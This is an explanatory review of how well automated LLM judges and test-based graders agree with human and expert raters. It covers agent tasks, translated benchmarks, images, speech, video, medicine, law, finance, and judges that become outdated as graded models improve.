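Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. This is good evidence that access to the result helps, because only the access changed. A stronger model can partly make up for lacking that access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini scored with them.

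The benefit of tools varied greatly by task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint files but less than two on databases. Some gains came almost entirely from recognising more successes, which is possible because F1 does not count correct rejections. The error rates for file tasks imply that 58 of the 129 attempts succeeded, so a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of 62. Both models scored about 60 on these tasks without tools. With tools, DeepSeek rose to 72.6 but still passed 49% of the failed attempts, compared with 50% before. On Excel files, by contrast, tools cut the share of failed attempts that GPT-5-mini passed from 37% to 9%.

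Most of the remaining errors happened after the judge had looked at the evidence. When DeepSeek was the judge, 56% of its errors on file tasks came from misreading tool output and 37% from reasoning badly about correct evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found those copies and noted that, read strictly, the task required moving them too. It still passed the attempt, on the grounds that the agent's interpretation was defensible.

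Shi and colleagues left out search questions whose answers change quickly, and office tasks with subjective instructions or an unstable final state. The gains therefore apply to results that don't change and a judge can check. Recreating the state of a live shop or someone's email account would be much harder.

### A 95% result that measures something else

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the software company Snowflake, report a much higher figure in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*. They divided the grading among LLM judges that each look for one kind of problem, such as a poor plan, the wrong tool or wasted steps. On 59 trajectories from a research agent, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked (95%). A single general judge found 154 (55%).

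The 95% is the share of the 281 marked errors that at least one judge found. A group of judges that flagged every step would score 100%. The paper also reports precision for each judge, from 37% to 88%, but these figures are consistent with having been calculated from the marked errors alone. If they were, flagging a correct step would not count against a judge.

A judge can catch most errors and still disagree with human scores. The efficiency judge caught 93% of efficiency errors but matched the human score, on a three-level scale, for only 36% of trajectories. All 59 trajectories came from one agent, and the judges were given a description of how that agent works and examples from the same dataset. This is sensible for debugging that agent, but it makes the results weak evidence of how well the judges would grade others. On 17 trajectories from Snowflake's own data agent, two of the judges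 matched human scores 82% of the time on average.

The headline figures of the four studies therefore can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | What the judges decide | Standard of comparison | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Whether a web agent succeeded | Experts' labels | Under 70% of the attempts that a judge passed were successes |
| Verma and colleagues | How good a plan is on four criteria | A scoring program | 77–82% average closeness to the program's scores |
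| Shi and colleagues | Whether an agent succeeded, or whether each item in a search result is right | Labels from people, scripts and, for some searches, other models | F1 of 72–77 with tools |
| Jia and colleagues | What an agent did wrong | Errors marked by people | 95% of the known errors found |

### Passing the tests and doing usable work

Even software tests, which may seem the safest graders because they run the code, have been validated only for a limited domain. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark built from reported problems in Python projects, tests whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) works, not whether the project's maintainers would accept it.

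METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures that difference. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches were which. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so maintainers' decisions are themselves noisy. To adjust for this, METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68.

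After that adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. In other cases the patch broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem, despite passing the tests.

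The tests seem to rarely reject good patches. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 reported problems, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the problems. Since the tests were too lenient by the maintainers' standard and the rules for web agents were too strict by the experts' standard, a developer can't assume that fixed checks always err in the same direction.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI models, which had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise a patch after comments. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's best, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current agents. There was weak evidence that the gap was growing, but that evidence largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

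Tests can also be poor measures of whether code works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed these tasks, and teams of five software engineers reviewed them separately. The agents' review found that 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the engineers' review found 34.1%. Some tests rejected working code because they required details that the task never mentioned. Others checked too little and passed incomplete work.

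The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be due to tests that check too little or to lucky guesses about unstated requirements. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Assessments of SWE-bench Verified also differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark is no longer a good measure of models' abilities, partly because models may have seen the tasks or solutions in training. This contamination can inflate a score even when every test is sound.

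### Changing the language as well

A company that uses an agent in Hindi may have evidence about judges of agents in English and about judges of short answers in Hindi, but neither covers judges of agents in Hindi. The system introduced in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which inspects the files a coding agent produces, came with instructions only in English. Its code stops with an error if a user selects another language.

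Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, translated the judge's instructions and the task requirements into Arabic, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, and native speakers reviewed the translations. The benchmark has 55 software tasks with 365 requirements. Six judge models checked the same work by three coding agents in each of five languages, for a total of 4,950 runs. The table shows the average percentage of requirements that four of the judges marked as satisfied.

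| Judge | English | Arabic | Turkish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 26.2 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 51.7 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 9.1 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.7 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 13.3 |

GPT-4o gave the highest scores in English and Gemini gave the highest in Arabic and Hindi, though Gemini's lead in Hindi was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 and Claude also swapped ranks. A higher score only means that the judge was more lenient about the same work, although the paper calls the judge that gave the highest scores the strongest. The four new languages had no human labels to show which judge was right.

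Some of the verdicts must still be wrong if the translations are faithful, because the work then satisfies the same requirements in both languages. GPT-4o's score was 18 points lower in Arabic, so at least about that share of its verdicts must be wrong in one language or the other. The English verdicts can't be assumed correct, since the six judges' English scores ranged from 3% to 45%. Part of this range may come from the researchers' cap of 2,048 tokens and 30 seconds per response, which could have cut off models that reason at length.

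The language of the judge's instructions also affected some scores. On 20 of the tasks, GPT-4o's score in Hindi was 42.8% with everything translated, but 23.2% when the judge's instructions stayed in English. Without human labels, it is unclear which score is more accurate. In Arabic, the two versions gave almost the same score. Tests on short answers and customer-support conversations had found that the language of the instructions made little difference, so a developer relying on them would not have expected the drop in Hindi. But those tests used other judges and languages, so the contrast doesn't prove that agent tasks make judges more sensitive to language.

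*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) extends the experiment to eight languages and 7,920 runs, and proposes a correction that needs no human labels. The method predicts a judge's score in one language from the judge's average and the language's average, then removes the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Applied to those four scores alone, the usual form of this calculation would put Gemini eight points ahead of GPT-4o in both English and Arabic. The order would then be consistent, but the calculation doesn't test whether Gemini was right to pass more of the work.

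*BabelJudge* (2026) avoids human labels in another way, by damaging reference answers and checking whether the judge prefers the originals. Its reliability score, which penalises bias, differed by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili for one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. It also includes nine ways of damaging an agent's trajectory. This is a cheap way to find judges that miss known faults, but it can't measure how often a judge would agree with Swahili speakers about the mistakes agents make in practice. A judge might notice every deleted tool call and still pass an agent that misunderstood a Swahili request and booked the wrong day.

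## How well do graders work on images, audio and video?

A judge of an image, a recording or a video must first perceive what is in it, then decide how good it is. It can go wrong at either step, and its overall agreement with human raters doesn't show which. Judges of text don't have the perception step, but some judges of web agents do, because they look at screenshots.

### Perception errors and judgement errors

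*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a perception error. An automated check had to confirm that a generated picture showed a dining table. Its object detector labelled the table a bench, so the check rejected the picture.

In a judgement error, the judge perceives the image correctly but gives the wrong verdict. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a judge that correctly reported, when asked directly, that a photograph gave no clue to a park's name, but still preferred an answer that named the park.

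A judge may also make little use of the image. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a photograph of a dog tied to a bench, with two descriptions, one of which included an invented inscription on the bench. The judge rejected that description in English because of the invented inscription, but in French it chose the same description and praised it for identifying the inscription correctly. The photograph hadn't changed, so the judge probably took the detail from the text it was grading.

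*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that removing the image lowered judges' performance only slightly. If a judge does almost as well without the image, its validation score is weak evidence that it can check an answer against a picture.

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often each kind of error occurs. They took correct answers to questions about images and made copies with the same plausible reasoning but a wrong visual detail, such as a colour or a count. Each judge had to choose the correct answer over the altered copy. They also asked each judge about the image directly, to check whether it could see the detail.

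| Judge | Right choice | Wrong choice, and wrong when asked directly | Wrong choice, but right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors came on items where it could answer the question about the image, so better image perception alone might not fix them. Some of these errors may still be failures to notice a detail, because a direct question points to the detail that matters, while a judge comparing two long answers has to find it. Park and colleagues trained the third judge on altered answers like those in the test, so the test favours it.

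The untrained judges were more than 80% accurate when the altered answer contained both a wrong visual detail and bad reasoning, but their accuracy fell by more than ten points when only the visual detail was wrong. Wrong answers in an ordinary validation often have both faults, so a judge can reject them without looking closely at the image.

### What benchmarks of image judges measure

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 4,000 pairs of responses, 1,000 for each of four tasks. In three tasks, models generated images, edited them or produced text with images, and three professional annotators compared each pair of results. The fourth task was reasoning about images, where the better response had the right answer and reasoning that three annotators all accepted. The table shows how often judges picked the response that people preferred, which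 would be 50% of the time if they guessed.

| Judge | Image from text | Image editing | Text with images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 74% and 80% depending on the task, while annotators agreed with one another on about 95% of the pairs in the three generation tasks. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but the way the researchers chose the pairs also exaggerates it. They first discarded pairs on which nine judge models gave almost unanimous verdicts, which left pairs that judges find hard. They then discarded pairs on which people disagreed, which raised the agreement rate among annotators.

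The filter may also have raised the judges' scores, because if all nine models made the same mistake on a pair, it would have looked easy and the researchers would have removed it. The benchmark is good for comparing judges, but a score of 74% doesn't predict how often a judge will agree with people on ordinary images. *MJ1* (2026) cites these results as evidence that multimodal judges lag behind text judges. That may be true, but showing it would require tests of similar difficulty in both media.

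Judges agreed with people up to 12 percentage points less often when both responses came from the same model than when they came from different models. Developers make this same-model comparison when choosing between two attempts. In the reasoning task, judges favoured responses that contained images. Their accuracy was 28 to 49 points higher when people preferred the response with an image than when people preferred the text-only one.

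### The same images in 25 languages

Laskar and colleagues' benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, combines images with 25 languages. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to translate questions and pairs of answers from English into 24 other languages, and kept the images the same. They tested 22 judges. These are some of the results on general questions about images:

| Judge | Average of 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
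|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 40.2% | 37.9% |

GPT-5's accuracy hardly varied by language, but it ranged from 88% on mathematical questions to 61% on general instructions. According to the paper, cheaper models often lose much of their accuracy in other languages despite doing well in English, and it cites Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's poor performance as an example. But that model did just as badly in English, so language can't be the main cause.

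Even when a judge's accuracy is similar across languages, the order in which it sees the two options can affect it more in some languages than in others. Laskar and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and measured how much the order changed a judge's accuracy. For the InternVL-3.5 models, the average difference was 16 points in English and 31 in other languages. For the Gemma 3 models, it was 5 points in English and 10 in other languages.

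The benchmark doesn't show whether judges agree with Kazakh speakers. The preference labels for general images come from the English originals, and those for a second set, of chart questions, come from GPT-5. Reusing an English label is reasonable when one answer describes an inscription that isn't in the photograph, because the photograph is the same in every language. It is riskier when an answer was preferred for its clarity, since translation can make it less clear. With a weaker translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1%, so poor translation could account for some of its low score in Kazakh. A native speaker checked only the Bengali translations.

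### GenEval: from a good match to a 17.7-point error

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) automatically checks whether an image generator follows simple instructions, such as showing two objects in particular colours. It uses existing vision models. An object detector trained on photographs finds the objects, and code counts them and compares their positions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identifies the colours. An image passes only if it matches every part of the instruction.

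To validate GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,200 images. A third of the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from another generator, IF-XL, and a third from a collection of web images. GenEval's judgments matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval's judgments matched theirs 91% of the time. The researchers warned that the detector had trouble with overlapping objects and clip art.

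GenEval became a standard test, and many papers used it to claim improvements of two or three points. Kamath and colleagues rechecked it on eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, using 23,226 human annotations. The last column of the table gives the score expected from a hypothetical grader that correctly classifies 83% of correct images and 83% of incorrect ones, whichever generator made them.

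| Generator | Human score | GenEval score | Constant 83% grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |

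GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. GenEval ranked Gemini third, while people ranked it first. When the generators were given more detailed versions of the instructions, people scored Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini at 95 to 97. GenEval scored them at 80 to 87, which made a nearly solved test appear to have more room for progress.

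Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in what generated images look like. The detector learned from photographs in which people usually view dining tables from above, with chairs around them, and newer generators don't always draw them that way. But the last column shows that the gap could have grown almost as much if the check's accuracy had never changed. If a share $p$ of the images is correct, the hypothetical grader reports

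$$0.83p + 0.17(1 - p)$$

Fewer than half of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images are correct, so wrong rejections and wrong passes nearly cancel, whereas almost all of Gemini's images are correct, so almost every error lowers the score. This simple formula comes within four points of GenEval's score for all eight generators. GenEval's accuracy on individual images from each generator would help to separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the close match in 2023 depended partly on how bad the generators were.

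The evidence of drift is better for VQAScore, a newer method that asks a vision-language model one question about whether the image shows what the prompt described. Kamath and colleagues tested it with three such models, released at different times. Each was good at telling correct images from incorrect ones if the images came from generators that existed when the model was released, and worse if they came from later generators. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of images that are correct.

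Their replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 longer prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Its grader, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model a separate question about each of the $N$ elements in the prompt. If the model gives probability $P_i$ to the right answer for element $i$, the image's score is

$$\left(P_1 \times P_2 \times \cdots \times P_N\right)^{1/N}$$

Soft-TIFA's AUROC was 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, and its accuracy fell less on newer generators. It ranked the eight generators almost as people did, with only Flux out of place. But its scores are too high. It gave Gemini 44.6, while people judged 31.0% of Gemini's images fully correct. The formula makes this likely, because an image still scores 0.63 if the model is certain that four elements are correct and puts the chance for a fifth at only 10%. A person would probably fail that image.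 GenEval 2 is therefore better for ranking generators than for estimating how often they succeed.

Researchers still use GenEval's original detector. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had rejected, but nobody checked those verdicts against human ratings. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still reports GenEval scores based on the original detector.

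### The words and the tone of speech

A text judge can use a transcript to grade what a voice assistant said. The transcript leaves out tone, pitch, rhythm and timing (paralinguistic cues), so grading those requires a judge that takes audio as input.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether audio language models acting as judges consider how words are spoken. They recorded the same words in two emotional versions and wrote a reply to suit each. The judge heard one recording and chose between the replies, so a judge that relied only on the words would be right half the time. In an easier test, the judge heard both recordings and matched them with the replies. The researchers also made conversations, averaging ten turns, in which the user became frustrated at different points, and the right reply depended on when and why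 that happened.

| Judge | Single remark, choose a reply | Single remark, match both | Conversation, choose a reply | Conversation, match both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| People (median) | 63.0% | not tested | 90.0% | not tested |

Although the 11 automated judges were told to pay attention to emotion, or to where it changed, none scored above 55% when choosing a reply in a conversation, while every person scored at least 87%. The test on single remarks is weaker, because most people did only slightly better than guessing. The labels were the emotions the researchers had asked the speech software to produce, and listeners often couldn't tell which emotion it was.

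Gemini's results on the matching task show that it can hear some of these differences. But a judge in real use hears only one version of what the user said, so the relevant figures are those for choosing a reply. Miller and colleagues also asked the judges to name the emotion, and to choose a reply after being told the emotion. On single remarks where Gemini 3 Pro did both tasks correctly, it still chose the wrong reply from the recording 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. Most of the speech was synthetic, but real recordings of the single remarks produced a very similar pattern of errors.

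*ParaS2S* (2025) found that audio models used as judges tend to infer the speaker's tone from the words. It therefore has separate models transcribe the speech and label features such as emotion and sarcasm, then gives those labels to a text judge. This makes perception errors easier to find, but the text judge can't use anything the labels leave out.

Audio judges may rank systems well. In *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), people and an automated judge compared 416 pairs of spoken responses. Their rankings of the systems correlated at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. This supports using the judge to choose between systems, but not to grade individual recordings.

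### Video, with and without sound

Some validations of video graders don't require anyone to watch a video. In *CineMME* (2026), a text judge compared models' answers about videos with written reference answers. On 110 answers, its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of two experts' scores, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports correlations between a judge and human raters of 0.82 for descriptions of sound and 0.73 for descriptions of images, though neither the judge nor the raters had access to the videos. These are good results for comparing the content of two texts, but if a reference description is wrong, the judge and the raters will make the same mistake.

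Judges that watch the video have more mixed results. *Video-Bench* (2025) reports that its judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but the average agreement was only 0.52. According to *Omni-Judge* (2026), earlier evaluators of this kind dealt almost entirely with silent video, although newer generators also produce sound.

*AVENUE* (2026) tests judges on edited video with sound. Its main judge, Qwen3-Omni, made the same choice between two edits as a person 67.0% of the time, while two people agreed 71.1% of the time. The paper calls the judge reliable on this basis. The gap looks larger when measured by Kendall's tau, which was 0.35 between the judge's rankings and people's, and 0.55 between people.

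A video judge can also rank systems in the same order as people but misjudge the size of the difference between them. *InteracVid* (2026) had people and a judge rate the same generated video responses to live chat. Both preferred videos made from ideal captions to videos made from captions that a model had planned. People put the difference at 0.43 points in one comparison and 0.38 in another, while the judge put it at 1.14 and 0.63. The judge also used a narrower range of scores for expressiveness than people did. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only ten videos for each version of the system.

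Such imbalances matter more when a judge supplies the reward in training. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a judge rewarded a model for describing both what it saw and what it heard. The two rewards had equal weight, but the judge gave the visual one about three times as often. After training, images affected the model's answers more than before, while the effect of sound hadn't changed. This shows that equal weights may not produce equal incentives. It doesn't prove that the judge was biased, because the model may have described images better than sounds.

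### Where human validation is missing

*Omni-Reward* (2025) includes preference labels for images, video, audio and 3D objects, so there is at least some evidence for each of these media. The larger gaps are in combinations of medium and language. Judges don't seem to have been compared with native speakers on images in most of MM-JudgeBench's languages, on tone of voice in languages other than English and Chinese, or on video with speech in languages other than English, though smaller studies may fill some of these gaps. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* used native speakers of eight languages, but its judge, Command-A, is a text model and can't assess tone of voice.

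A company with a Hindi voice assistant could run a first check without collecting many ratings. One speaker could record the same 50 requests calmly and angrily, and a few native listeners could confirm that the difference is clear and calls for different replies. If the judge scores the same reply higher for both recordings of a request, it is probably grading only the words.

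## Does a validation hold for specialist subjects and newer models?

A judge can be used outside the setting where it was validated even if the language, length and medium stay the same. For example, a developer might start using it to grade medical advice, or replace the model it grades with a newer one. Such a change is easy to overlook because the judge's input is still short English text.

### Experts and lay people in 2024

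Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of advice on diet and mental health. They wrote 25 questions for each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. For each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay people chose the better answer to each question.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
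|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

A team that validated GPT-4 with lay people would have found the usual 80% agreement, even though GPT-4 often disagreed with experts on the same answers. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted text that a client could follow.

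The researchers suspect that GPT-4 learned lay preferences because lay people supplied most of the feedback used in its training, but they didn't test this. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert produced a gain of four points, or one question out of 25.

### Medicine with current judges

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared newer automated graders with physicians on five tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 scored answers using the same published criteria as the physicians.

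| Task | Physicians with one another | Best judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| *NEJM* clinicopathological cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best judge matched physicians on three tasks, but identifying that judge required the physicians' scores. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 28% to 30% of answers, so a hospital that picked Claude for its results on emergency cases would have made a poor choice for the landmark cases. A single correction could not have fixed Claude's scores, because its average was 17 points below the physicians' on the clinicopathological cases and 4 points above it on the emergency cases.

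Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases per task. The resulting judge, PrecepTron, agreed with physicians 4 to 15 points more than the original model did, and it reached the physicians' own level of agreement on three tasks. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead gave mixed results, and it lowered agreement on the Healer cases from 76% to 67%. However, PrecepTron learns the standard of a particular panel, and the researchers suspect that one of its generous scores reflects a lenient physician in the training data.

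Other medical studies show a similar spread. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Among 13 that reported percentage agreement with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. It tended to be near the bottom of that range for open-ended counselling. In one of the reviewed studies, an LLM judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

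*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the combined scores of several LLM judges came closer to an expert panel's scores than a second human panel's did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), by contrast, all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, which seems sensible given how much the results vary.

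### Law and finance

Judges do well in law and finance when experts have already written down what a good answer must contain. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,100 questions, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. On 101 of these, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.60, and experts agreed with one another at 0.59. Claude Haiku 4.5 was lower, at 0.54. As with MultiChallenge's yes-or-no questions, the judges only had to check criteria that a person had written.

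*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such criteria help. Its tasks involve building spreadsheets that value companies or forecast their results, so the format changes as well as the subject. The scores given by the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with experts' scores at 0.20 when it used a coarse guideline by someone without financial expertise, and at 0.62 when it used detailed criteria written by a finance professional.

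The automated judge consistently overrated AI-built spreadsheets. Experts gave GPT-5.4 an average of 71% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 62% on ten tasks, while the judge gave them 88% and 83% across all 25 tasks. The exact gap is uncertain because the averages cover different sets of tasks. The experts also said that six of Opus's ten spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild than to fix, which a high average score would hide.

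*BenGER* provides evidence that a judge's accuracy can depend on who wrote the answer. On German legal cases, the scores of its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation with human reviewers' scores of 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.64 for AI-written ones. The researchers also tested whether the judge could replace each of five reviewers. It passed for three of them on human-written solutions and for none on AI-written ones. All six judges they tried did worse on the AI-written solutions. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 15 AI-written solutions, but a judge validated on students' work needs another check before it grades AI models.

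### The shelf life of a trained judge

A validation often covers responses from only one model. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a judge and trained annotators on 3,864 items, but all the responses came from GLM-5. The paper warns that this is not an exhaustive validation for other models' outputs.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied what happens when the graded models improve. Nine models answered olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. The four weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the five stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The stronger models were mostly newer, so the two groups stand in for older and newer generations.

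Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. It got credit only if it picked correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Both groups had the same problems, so harder questions can't explain a drop in accuracy.

The researchers trained three open models as judges, using three methods: imitating correct verdicts, learning to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones (known as DPO), and both together. If $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ is the accuracy on stronger models' answers of a judge trained on weaker models' answers, then

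$$\text{future-proofing} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{backward compatibility} = A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones (future-proofing) for all nine combinations of model and method, losing 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Results were better for judges trained on newer answers and tested on older ones (backward compatibility), ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A developer who retrains a judge on newer answers can therefore usually keep using it on older ones.

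New questions often lowered the judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen. The largest loss was 10.2 points. The judges may have partly memorised the solutions to their training questions. A validation that reuses a judge's training questions would overstate the judge's accuracy on other questions, even if every answer is new.

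Old training data are only part of the reason judges lose accuracy on stronger models' answers. Judges trained on stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them than judges trained on weaker models' answers. But the three judges were already 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on those answers before any training, though some of their scores were close to guessing.

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried continual training, in which a judge trained on weaker models' answers gets some further training on stronger models' answers. They tested this only with DPO. The table shows accuracy on problems the judges hadn't seen.

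| Judge | Trained on weaker, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker, tested on stronger | Continual training, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.4% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continual training recovered nearly half of the available gain for Llama, about a sixth for Mistral and none for Ministral. The paper's scores show that retraining from scratch kept an advantage of about four points for each judge, although the paper says this advantage largely disappears. Mistral's gap between accuracy on weaker and stronger models' answers also narrowed, which the paper counts as better adaptation, but this was mostly because its accuracy on the weaker models' answers fell. Continual training ran for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800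 for training from scratch, so a longer update might recover more.

On MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions depend more on knowledge, future-proofing losses were at most 1.8 points. All the graded models date from June 2024 to March 2025, and the judges are small by current standards. The study is good evidence that trained judges can become outdated, but it doesn't show how quickly this would happen to a leading model used as a judge with a good prompt.

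### When the judge itself changes

A judge can also change while the graded model stays the same. Many developers use a judge through a vendor's online service, and the vendor may update the model behind a name without the developer noticing. A product's score could then rise even though the product is no better. Different judges can give the same answers very different scores. On Buckley and colleagues' landmark cases, the average score was 74% with Gemini as the judge and 57% with Claude. Those judges come from different companies, so an update to one model may well have a smaller effect.

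After an unannounced update to a judge model, a developer may unknowingly compare last month's scores from one judge with this month's from another. A planned change is easier to handle because the developer can re-score the old answers with the new judge. *BenGER* replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini as its main judge and re-scored every answer, and its conclusions about the broad tiers of models didn't change.

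*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which gives advice for finance, recommends keeping the judge on one version and having experts periodically check its scores, with human-rated answers as a reference. A hospital that runs an open model such as PrecepTron on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely.

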